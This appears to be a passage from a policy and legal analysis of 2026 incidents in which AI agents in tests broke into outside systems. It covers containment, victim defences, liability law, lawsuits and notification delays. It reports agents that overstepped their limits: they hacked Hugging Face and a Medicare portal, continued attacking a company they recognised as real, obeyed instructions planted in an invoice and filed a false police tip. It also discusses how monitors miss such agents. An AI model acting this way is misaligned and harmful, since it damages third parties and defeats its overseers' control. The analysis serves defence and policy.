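Real attempts aren't independent, since agents share what they learn and one success can open the way for the rest. The calculation still shows why an operator running thousands of agents can't rely on barriers alone. Monitoring helps because each of the 700 attempts is also a chance for the operator to notice and stop the run.

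Anthropic's accidents called for a much simpler defence. Someone could have discovered that the machines were online by testing the connection from inside them before the exercise. Practice 1 already includes testing controls before relying on them.

### When the operator is the attacker

Containment works against accidents because the operator wants to contain the agent, pays for monitoring, responds to alarms and can switch the agent off. In deliberate misuse, the operator is the attacker, who has no reason to contain the agents except perhaps to keep them on the chosen targets. The developer, the companies whose infrastructure the attacker uses, and the victim must therefore provide all the protection.

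If a model is openly downloadable, its developer cannot intervene when someone misuses it. Mittelsteadt and colleagues worry most about a sophisticated attack launched with such a model on private machines, where no cloud provider could intervene either. That leaves only the victim's own defences and any outside services the attack passes through.

The asymmetry is weaker inside an organisation, because the person who instructs an agent may not control what it can access. When the wholesaler's finance manager told her agent to break into the supplier's server, the company's IT staff could have confined it to the supplier's portal. The same limit would have stopped the agent that found a stray key and the one that followed the instructions in the fraudster's invoice. An organisation that restricts its agents to prevent accidents therefore also protects outsiders from its dishonest employees.

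The operator's controls matter most against agent hijacking, because an attacker who takes over an agent gains only the access the agent already has. In May, CISA (2026) and five partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

Detecting and containing a hijacked agent is harder. At a NIST workshop in May, participants warned that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may miss a planted instruction, ExecutiveGov reports. They also warned that disconnecting one machine may not be enough, because an agent can have access to many connected services, and wanted responders to be able to cancel the agent's credentials and permissions as well. These are practitioners' judgements rather than measured results.

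Practice 3 of the October practices doesn't list the accounts and access tokens an agent uses among the things to monitor, as the Mitiga executive complains in TechRadar. He argues that the system receiving a request should keep its own log, where the agent can't alter it. That is good advice for any kind of intrusion, because investigators can then check the agent's account of its actions against a record it didn't write.

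### Measures at the potential victim

CISA's November advice on agentic offensive frameworks begins with reducing exposure. An outside agent can't directly attack a service that is off the internet. Patching software promptly closes known flaws. Phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key, makes a stolen password much less useful. Segmentation puts barriers inside a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the others. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that the NSA gives similar advice about attackers who use AI, and adds that companies should keep an inventory of what is on their networks.

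To detect intruders, CISA recommends storing logs in a separate, protected system and watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. This suits the noisy frameworks attackers use now, but watching for bursts may work less well later. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect some agents to keep their activity below the level that triggers alarms and to blend in with the legitimate agents on a company's network.

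Companies also need someone with the authority to act quickly. CISA tells them to name people who may carry out containment measures that the company has approved and tested in advance. The fastest ARTEX intrusions gained administrator privileges in under three hours, and finding a manager willing to disconnect an important server could take that long at night.

TechTarget reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends decoys, which CISA's alert doesn't mention. A decoy is a fake server, file or key that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any contact with it is a warning, whatever the intruder's motive. Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments to fund decoys designed to attract AI agents, which would also show how such agents behave in real attacks. Different agents might need different bait. A criminal's agent would probably go for passwords or payment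 data, whereas OpenAI's agents would have been more likely to go for a dataset that seemed to contain records of a hacking test.

The documented cases show which of these measures would probably have mattered:

| Case | Kind | What would probably have helped the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Accident | Cancelling exposed tokens; stronger barriers between groups of servers |
| Company that Claude Opus 4.7 entered | Accident | Ordinary security, since the model used basic techniques |
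| Mythos 5's malicious package | Accident | Opening unknown packages only on isolated machines that hold no useful credentials |
| Indian organisations | Both | Cancelling exposed keys; closing forgotten test interfaces |
| PaperCut | Attack | Patching within four days, or keeping the server off the internet |
| JADEPUFFER | Attack | Keeping the first server off the internet; keeping a separate backup of the database |
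| GTG-1002 | Attack | Phishing-resistant login and segmentation, since the group used stolen logins to get further in |

Patching shows the sharpest contrast in the table. PaperCut's customers had four days to apply a fix, but Hugging Face could not patch the flaws that the agents used because nobody had reported them. This difference comes from the agents' skill, not their motive. A criminal with an equally capable model could also find unknown flaws, and Opus 4.7 got in by accident without needing any unknown flaws.

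Exposed credentials were a problem in both kinds of case. According to OpenAI, its agents found 14 working Hugging Face access tokens in a public dataset that Hugging Face hosted, each allowing its holder to make changes. A second login step wouldn't have stopped the agents, since a token normally works without one. Hugging Face could have searched its public datasets for exposed tokens and cancelled them. This might only have delayed the agents, because they had so much time and so many other leads, but a delay gives the operator and the victim longer to notice.

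### Whether one set of defences serves both

Practitioners who see a single threat are mostly right about the victim's defences, because nearly every measure in the table of cases would work the same way against an accident and an attack. Even OpenAI, which calls autonomous groups of agents a dramatic shift in what attackers can do, concludes that least privilege, segmentation and strong authentication remain vital. It also expects criminals to copy and improve on the July agents' methods. If they do, a company that learns from an accident will be better prepared for an attack.

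The claim fails for everyone else:

| Defence | Control incident | Deliberate misuse | Hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Little effect, because the request is harmless | Stop requests that the model recognises as harmful | Help if the model recognises the planted request |
| Training to respect limits | Important, but not reliable alone | Little effect when the operator sets the limits | Helps if the model doesn't take orders from what it reads |
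| Classifiers | Help where hacking is out of place; tests may switch them off | Help if the developer hosts the model | May catch the harmful step |
| Customer checks and bans | No effect | Add cost and delay; attackers may switch models | Hit the wrong party |
| Least privilege and allowlists at the operator | Strong | No effect on an outside attacker; strong against dishonest employees | Strong |
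| Monitoring and shutdown at the operator | Strong if someone acts in time | No effect on an outside attacker | Partial, because a planted instruction can be hard to spot |
| Exposure, patching, login and segmentation at the victim | Strong against ordinary weaknesses | The same | The same |
| Decoys at the victim | Give a warning if the agent takes the bait | The same | The same |

A government needs both misuse safeguards and containment to address the two threats, because misuse safeguards alone would not prevent most accidents and containment alone would not stop most attackers. NIST's plans reflect this. According to MeriTalk, it is keeping its guidance on agents that exceed their task during training and testing separate from its guidance on cyberattacks, in a different document.

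Victims also need to add to their standard plan whom to call at a supplier and what to request. A readiness checklist from SANS has companies check whether they know both in case a supplier's internal test breaches their systems. In an accident, that call could get the agents shut down and their records preserved, but a criminal behind a deliberate attack offers no such contact.

Familiar defences may also be less effective against agents of either kind. Ordinary malicious software does the same thing on every machine it infects, so one patch or shared description can stop it everywhere. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that an agent can change its approach at each step. The JADEPUFFER agent did so after a failed login. Closing one route still helps, but defenders cannot assume that an agent blocked there will also fail elsewhere.

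### Safety tests that run without safeguards

The two sets of defences sometimes interfere with each other, because developers switch off misuse safeguards to measure what a model can do. Without those safeguards, an error in the sandbox matters much more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the July models as "operating under reduced safeguards". CISA says the October practices are particularly for unreleased agents of this kind, according to The Vanguard USA.

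OpenAI accepts that it must rely more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how a model will behave. Once a model is in wider use and needs access to real systems, the company must rely more on the model's own conduct and the software around it.

The conflict is limited, though. Testing whether a model can exploit a named flaw requires switching off any classifier that would block the exploit, but not letting the model attack other people's systems. OpenAI could have kept its standing instructions about staying within bounds, or had a reviewer block any action outside the target. Either safeguard might have lowered some models' scores by making them more cautious, but a developer can measure that effect in a fully simulated network.

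There was even less reason to leave the monitors off, because a monitor that only watches uses computing power but doesn't stop the model from solving the task or affect what the test is meant to measure. The test's purpose explains why the July agents had no safeguard against hacking, but they lacked a working monitor for misalignment because of where OpenAI chose to run one. In TechTarget, Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance describes the result as "a sandbox with a hole" in a system that seems to have had no monitoring.

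### Safeguards that block the victim

Misuse safeguards can also hinder the people they are meant to protect. They forced Hugging Face to analyse the break-in with GLM-5.2 instead of a commercial model. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the irony that an American company attacked by an American model used a Chinese one to defend itself.

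The account comes from Hugging Face itself, but it is plausible. Attack logs contain the attacker's commands, and a request to explain those commands looks much like a request for help with hacking.

Hugging Face could perhaps have avoided the problem. The commentator thezvi points out in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that it was using the companies' standard services and hadn't joined the programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for trusted security users. He also notes that GLM-5.2 didn't prevent the attack, which had already succeeded. Both points are fair, but a small company may never have heard of such programmes before its first serious incident, and an approval that takes days would come too late.

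Running a model locally also lets victims analyse logs full of live credentials without sending them to an outside company. But attackers can run the same model, with no developer monitoring them. The PaperCut attacker used a model from DeepSeek, which also publishes models for anyone to download. Restricting downloadable models might therefore hamper some attackers while taking away the tool that Hugging Face fell back on. Giving defenders easier access would avoid that trade-off, but only if developers can verify them in advance.

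SANS asks companies whether they could switch to a model they control, without first going through procurement, if their usual provider refused to process their evidence during an incident. A company can test for such refusals beforehand by giving its usual model the logs of an old attack, with the credentials removed.

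## Who is liable when nobody intended the break-in

After a break-in, the victim wants to know who will pay for the damage, and prosecutors want to know whether anyone committed a crime. If the attack was deliberate, liability is clear even if the police never find the culprit. Someone who orders an agent to break into a stranger's server is responsible for the break-in, as he would be with any other tool. After a control incident, the victim may learn which company ran the agent but still struggle to identify a crime that anyone there committed.

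### What computer-crime laws require

Computer-crime laws mostly punish people for what they meant to do. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding the access one has. The act also has three offences for damage, as worded in VictimLaw's *18 U.S.C. § 1030* (2018). The first covers a person who knowingly sends a program or command and intentionally causes damage. The second covers a person who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. The third also requires intentional entry without authorisation, but it covers any resulting damage that leads to a loss, whatever the person's state of mind about the damage.

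Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person is guilty of unauthorised access only if he makes a computer do something with intent to gain access to a program or data, and knows at the time that the access is unauthorised. He needn't have a particular computer in mind, so a criminal who tells an agent to get into whatever it can find is guilty even if he never learns who the victims are. A more serious offence requires only recklessness about damage, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

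The Budapest Convention of 2001, the main international treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to criminalise intentional access to a computer system "without right". It also requires them to make companies liable when poor supervision by someone senior allowed a person under the company's authority to commit an offence for its benefit. The offender must be a "natural person", meaning a human, so this second requirement does not cover a badly supervised AI agent.

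All three texts therefore allow for damage or victims that nobody planned, but they require a human who intended the access.

### Morris's worm

*United States v. Morris*, decided by the Second Circuit in 1991, is the best precedent for software that goes further than its maker intended. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Morris Case Brief*, he wanted to demonstrate security flaws in computer networks and didn't mean to disrupt anyone's work. The worm spread by exploiting bugs in two common programs, using links that let users of one computer into another without a password, and guessing passwords.

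Morris had foreseen that copies might pile up on one machine and slow it down, so he made the worm check whether a computer already had a copy and normally move on if it did. But administrators could have kept the worm out by making their computers falsely report having a copy, so he made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often computers would be checked. Computers at universities, military sites and medical research centres crashed or stopped responding, and dealing with the worm cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000.

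On appeal, Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the damage as well as the access. The court held that "intentionally" in the law of the time applied only to the access. Morris also argued that he had merely gone beyond the access he already had, since he held accounts at several universities. The court rejected that too, because he had built the worm to reach computers where he had no account. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, according to a University of Illinois lecture.

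Morris's rule survives in the CFAA offence that requires no particular state of mind about damage. It helps prosecutors when a criminal loses control of his agents. If the PaperCut attacker's agents entered computers in countries he had told them to avoid, he could hardly defend himself by saying that he had meant to break into different computers.

The judgment is much less useful against an operator who didn't intend any break-in. The court relied partly on a 1986 amendment in which Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the words about access. Senators wanted to spare people who get into someone else's files by mistake. OpenAI's engineers intended their agents to attack targets on OpenAI's own machines, which they had a right to do. Morris wrote his worm himself and meant it to enter strangers' computers, but no OpenAI engineer chose Hugging Face as a target or wrote the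 code that got in.

A prosecutor might reply that OpenAI had been warned when it restarted the test in July, because agents taking the test had seized an internal system in June. This is decent evidence of recklessness, which in law usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without a good reason. But under the CFAA, recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must be intentional, and taking the risk that something will happen is not the same as intending it.

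The agents' own notes don't supply the missing guilty mind either. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American case law, treats a program as an instrument of the person using it, as Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains. A company therefore can't disown its software as it might an employee who acted on his own. But a tool has no guilty mind for a prosecutor to attribute to the company. The July agents wrote that nobody had authorised them to attack Hugging Face. Those remarks would have been damning if employees had written them, but because the agents are tools, the prosecutor still needs a human who knew.

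Anthropic's engineers are even better protected. They wanted Claude to break into the company it was given as a target, but they believed the company was imaginary. Someone who honestly thinks a server is a mock-up doesn't know that entering it is unauthorised.

The wholesaler's finance manager has a weaker defense, even if she typed only "get me those statements, whatever it takes". American courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided finding out. A manager who expected the agent to break in and deliberately didn't ask how it got the files might be convicted, though her lawyer would argue that she had no idea what the agent could do.

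### Two lawsuits in California

The first lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack tests how broadly a law that requires knowledge applies. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, filed it against OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. The suit relies on California's hacking law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST wants a court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's systems, directly or through its agents, and is not seeking damages.

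In *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, Atkins (2026) writes that LASST argues OpenAI knew its agents were "running amok" before the attack. The facts support that claim, but OpenAI appears not to have learned that the agents had broken into Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. The case may depend on whether the law requires OpenAI to have known about the break-in itself or only that its agents had escaped.

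LASST also cites a section of California's Civil Code, in force since January 2026, that bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". A plaintiff must still prove every part of the claim, including knowledge if the claim requires it, so OpenAI could still argue that nobody at the company knew. A defendant may also dispute causation, foreseeability and other people's share of the fault, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows.

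The other difficulty is that nobody hacked LASST. California's hacking law gives a claim to the owner of the computer, and Hugging Face had indicated that it wouldn't sue, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). LASST therefore sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws but requires it to have lost money or property. LASST claims as its loss the dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing regulators and the public. That argument has some support, since California's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss in a 2023 case that a doctors' association brought against an insurer. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

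California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which means endangering or obstructing the public at large. He doesn't need to show that he lost anything. He says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He doesn't claim that OpenAI wanted the attack. He also accuses the company of deceiving the public about its safeguards, which he could prove without showing that anyone there intended or foresaw a break-in.

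The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. OpenAI had disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, which adds that the larger figure doesn't mean 80 successful attacks. No court has tested the allegations. OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it is not a defence, and if anything it supports the argument that such incidents are foreseeable.

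Bonta is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the total would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could count far more violations, such as one for each customer the company misled. If it doesn't, the fines would matter much less than the orders Bonta wants, which would make OpenAI change how it works and give up profits from risky practices.

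### Negligence and faulty products

A victim that wanted compensation would probably start with negligence, which requires no bad intent. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises the state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill" in managing their property. The victim has to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a kind of loss the law compensates.

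Judges sometimes define carelessness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A precaution is required if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose that monitoring a test would cost $300,000 and would remove a 2% chance of a break-in that costs outsiders $10 million. Then

P × L = 0.02 × $10,000,000 = $200,000

and leaving the monitors off isn't careless. If agents in the same test have just seized one of the operator's own systems, a reasonable person might put the chance at 20%. The expected loss is then $2 million, and leaving the monitors off is plainly careless. This is why the warnings of May and June matter more in a negligence case than in a criminal one.

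The type of loss may be a harder problem for the victim. American courts often refuse to compensate for negligence that costs someone money without injuring a person or damaging property. California's Supreme Court applied that rule in 2019 to businesses that had lost income because of a nearby gas leak. The rule might also prevent a company from recovering its losses if an agent read its files without altering them and most of the cost was for investigators. A defendant could also point to the victim's own mistakes. Hugging Face reported two flaws in the software that processes its datasets, and a court could reduce damages because of them.

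Under product liability, a seller can in principle be liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care. Courts used to doubt that software was a product, but that is changing. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead, as Dickinson Wright notes. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would settle the question by classing AI systems as products, according to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office.

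But product liability covers things that companies sell or distribute. It fits the PocketOS case, which involved a commercial coding agent, much better than the Hugging Face case, where most of the attackers ran on an unreleased model. The European Union's new product-liability directive is also limited. It covers software, including AI, in products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but only individuals can claim, and they can claim for lost data only if they didn't use it for professional purposes. The victims in nearly all the break-ins of 2026 were organisations.

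### Consumer protection and contracts

Consumer-protection agencies have an easier task than prosecutors. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant any harm. It can act against misleading claims, and against practices likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Bot Mutiny reports that in late September the FTC confirmed it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. According to Axios, the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so we can infer little from it about whether the FTC thinks the attack was unlawful.

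On 4 August, attorneys general from several states responded to the attack with the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), which told OpenAI that it may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws and asked it to preserve its records. Because these laws protect consumers, if an agent breaks into a company and touches no personal data, an agency enforcing them has to explain which consumers were injured or misled.

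A contract can make a company liable for a loss even if the company was not at fault. If the supplier's terms for its customer portal forbid customers to enter other systems, the wholesaler has probably broken them when its agent uses the key it found, whatever anyone intended. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so Hugging Face might have had a similar claim against it. Courts are also unlikely to let a company treat its software as a separate party. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its website's chatbot had told a passenger, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

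AI companies use contracts to pass losses to their customers. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated commercial terms of one of the biggest providers, which make the business customer "solely responsible" if the AI makes a mistake. Such a term can prevent the wholesaler from recovering its costs from the developer, but it can't stop the supplier from suing the developer, because the supplier never agreed to it. It also puts the loss on the party that knows least about why the model behaves as it does. The wholesaler could have limited the agent's access to the shared drive and should be held responsible for not doing so, but it had no way to know that the model would treat a stranger's key as one it was allowed to use.

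### The AI Agent Accountability Act

To close the gap in criminal law, US senators Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. It would extend the CFAA to companies and people whose agents hack. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the bill's separate rules for operators and developers.

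| | Operators | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | Anyone who fails to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place |
| State of mind | Knowledge that they are running the agent, plus recklessness | They knew, or had reason to know, that the agent could hack |
| Consequences | Liability under the CFAA; lawsuits by federal and state attorneys general to block the conduct | Criminal and civil liability; the same lawsuits |

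That summary describes the agent as acting "recklessly", which makes little sense in law because recklessness requires a mind aware of a risk. Hawley more clearly attributed the recklessness to users, writing that they would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. On that reading, a prosecutor would no longer have to show that anyone intended the access. The proposal would also increase criminal penalties, and Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies could "face prison time".

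Hawley's argument is mainly about incentives. He told a Senate hearing on 30 September that companies might "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their agents if they knew they would be liable for what the agents did. Liability might change decisions like OpenAI's choice to run the July test without its misalignment monitors. The company has to pay for the computing power that monitors use, while other people bear much of the cost of a break-in.

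The developers' standard is the more contentious one. "Had reason to know" is the language of negligence, and criminal law seldom sends people to prison for negligence unless somebody has died. Every leading developer also tests its models for hacking skill and publishes the results, so it always has reason to know. Its liability would then depend entirely on what counts as a "reasonable" safeguard, which a jury might have to decide after a disaster. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told the same hearing that agents work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail. A reasonable safeguard would therefore have to mean automatic monitoring and containment, and standards for those are only now appearing.

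A developer might also worry that its test results could be used as evidence against it. The phrase "had reason to know" mostly addresses this worry, because a company that avoided testing could still be liable. Liability is harder to resolve for developers that publish their models for anyone to download, because users can remove the safeguards. If the law treated removable safeguards as unreasonable, it could end the release of such models in the United States without Congress having voted to end it.

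President Trump objects more broadly to new rules on AI, which he has repeatedly rejected because he thinks they would hold back American technology. The White House prefers voluntary commitments that it calls "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal pointed out at the hearing that companies could stop honoring them.

The bill isn't law. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen "if it passes". Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, so the sponsors will probably have to introduce it again. Even if it passed, it couldn't create criminal liability for the Hugging Face attack, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive punishment.

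### When the agent enters a foreign government's system

Intent matters less between states. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts largely accept them as law. A state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its organs, such as ministries, armed forces and police, is always attributable to it. A private company's conduct normally isn't, unless the state instructed the company to act, directed or controlled the conduct, or later adopted it as its own.

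In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice applied a demanding version of the control test. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels, but the court didn't hold it responsible for their abuses because it hadn't had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. Licensing an AI laboratory, buying its products or signing a voluntary accord with it gives a government far less control than that. The United States was therefore not responsible for the act itself when OpenAI's agent took files from Australia's Medicare portal.

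The UK's AI Security Institute is in a different position because it is part of the British government. A state is responsible for what its government bodies do, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so Britain couldn't avoid responsibility by showing that nobody at the institute wanted an agent to deceive programmers on GitHub. It is much less certain that Britain breached any obligation. France and the Netherlands, among others, hold that intruding into computers on another state's territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain's official position is that no such specific rule exists for cyber operations that fall short of prohibited intervention in another state's affairs. The case for a breach would be weak under either view if an agent accidentally attacked a privately run software project, but serious under the French and Dutch view if it accidentally attacked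 a foreign ministry's servers.

A state may also have to restrain private companies on its territory. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that killed British sailors in its waters. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had given no warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It stated that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states. This duty, which lawyers call due diligence, requires a state that knows of serious harm coming from its territory to take the measures it reasonably can, but not to guarantee success.

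Governments disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace or is merely good practice. If it is binding, the US government wasn't in breach while it didn't know about the Medicare intrusion. It would have a weaker excuse for another intrusion, because American officials have known since the summer's disclosures that agents from American laboratories escape from tests. A foreign government could reasonably ask what those officials have done to prevent it.

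The victim state has few remedies against another state in such a case. It can prosecute or sue the company under its own law, though it will face the same difficulties about intent, or it can stop buying the company's products. It can take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, only against a state that has itself broken international law. If a government mistakes a private laboratory's accident for espionage and disables an American network in retaliation, it breaks the law itself, because a state that takes countermeasures is responsible if its judgment is wrong. A narrow exception called necessity allows a state to act against a grave and imminent danger without proving who is behind it. Necessity could justify cutting off an agent that was about to shut down a power grid, but it could hardly justify retaliating for copied files.

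### Whether a person is always responsible

Bonta, like the FTC's chairman, denies that the AI acted by itself. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and called the Hugging Face attack the "predictable result" of OpenAI's culture, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Whether a person is always responsible depends on what "responsible" means. A person is causally responsible if the break-in wouldn't have happened without something he did or failed to do. He is morally responsible if he deserves blame, which generally requires that he could have known better and acted otherwise. He is legally responsible if a court can punish him or make him pay.

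The break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7 are a good test case for liability because several parties contributed to them. Anthropic was both the developer and the operator. Irregular, the evaluator, supplied the test environment and the fictional target, which shared a real company's name.

| Party | What it contributed | Blame | Possible legal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic as developer | Trained a model that carried on after recognising a real company | Some, if it had reason to expect this | Negligence in training; product liability fits badly, because this was a test and not a sale |
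| Anthropic as operator | Told the model that it was offline without checking, and ran it without monitoring | Considerable, since a simple connection test would have exposed the mistake | Negligence |
| Irregular as evaluator | Chose the name and ran the environment | Considerable, since a web search would have found the real company | Negligence; perhaps also breach of its contract with Anthropic |
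| The company that Claude entered | Left weaknesses that basic techniques could exploit | Little, since it had no part in the test | None against it, but a court might reduce its damages |

The view that a person is always responsible is true in the causal sense, because people are involved at every point, but that is true of almost any accident. The view is also mostly true in civil law. A court could divide the loss between Anthropic and Irregular without deciding what Claude understood, provided negligence law covers the kind of loss the victim suffered. In criminal law the view is false, because nobody at either firm knew that Claude was attacking a real company.

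Moral responsibility is the hardest to divide. The engineers deserve blame for not checking the connection, but less for what followed, when Claude noted that the company was real and continued the attack. A human contractor who did that would bear most of the blame for it. Philosophers disagree about whether Claude can deserve blame. If it can't, its share doesn't automatically pass to the engineers, who may have had no good reason to expect Claude to continue. Philosophers call this unassigned share a responsibility gap.

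The law can make somebody pay damages even though the gap remains. Under the old common-law rules on animals, a person who keeps a tiger is liable for the harm it does however careful he has been, while a dog's owner is traditionally liable without proof of carelessness only if he knew the dog was dangerous. Neither rule requires that the owner intended harm. Hawley and Murphy's standard for developers resembles the rule for dogs, but adds a defence of reasonable safeguards and a possible prison sentence. A legislature that thinks nobody can yet train an agent to respect limits reliably might prefer the rule for tigers, with damages and no prison. Developers would then pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented, and would have to insure against them or run fewer such tests.

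## Who must be told, and how fast

A victim can't sue over a break-in or cancel the stolen keys until it knows about the break-in. In a deliberate attack, the operator is the attacker and will keep quiet, so the law relies on the victim to notice. After a control incident, the operator may hold the only record of what its agent did. The operator's report matters a great deal because victims often miss these intrusions. None of the Indian organisations that AI companies' agents entered had noticed anything. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, didn't notice either, and that the official investigation will examine why.

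Some control incidents give the victim almost nothing to notice. In July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. Nobody had broken in, so the police had no intrusion to find in their logs. Their filter marked the tip as spam, and they learned where it came from only when Anthropic told them.

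### How long victims waited

| Affected party and operator | Event in 2026 | Operator found it | Operator gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia (OpenAI) | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | July | No confirmed date; Anthropic told the public in July |
| Google's case | May | No confirmed date | Roughly four months later |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |

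The Australian dates are the best documented. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* takes them from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. It was already 19 June in Australia when the agent got in. OpenAI doesn't defend the delay. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it apologises and admits that it should have handled its response better.

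The Philadelphia dates come from the police, who say Anthropic contacted them on 7 October. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) puts the notice on 8 October, after Anthropic had finished its technical checks. The two sides met on 8 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), and that meeting may explain the difference. The figure for Google is the weakest because it comes from the Mitiga executive's opinion piece in TechRadar, not from Google or a victim.

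Services Australia waited 84 days. OpenAI took up to 55 of them to find the break-in and at least 29 more to report it. In Philadelphia, Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine to report it. Suppose that both companies had been under a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery:

Services Australia: 55 + 3 = 58 days at most, instead of 84

Philadelphia police: 72 + 3 = 75 days, instead of 81

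Under the deadline, the Australians would have heard nearly four weeks sooner, but the police only six days sooner. A deadline that runs from discovery doesn't help a victim while the operator's records go unread, and it may even reward a company for not looking. OpenAI found the Medicare case only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of old runs. To shorten the whole wait between incident and notice, a rule would also have to require operators to monitor their agents.

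The recipient can lose time too. OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am to a public address for security tips, and described a "security vulnerability" that one of its models had found. Staff opened the email about 35 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the incident "low" in impact and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about it on 19 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that the responsible minister admitted staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. A phone call to a senior security official would have been harder to overlook than another email about a vulnerability.

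### Early notice or full analysis

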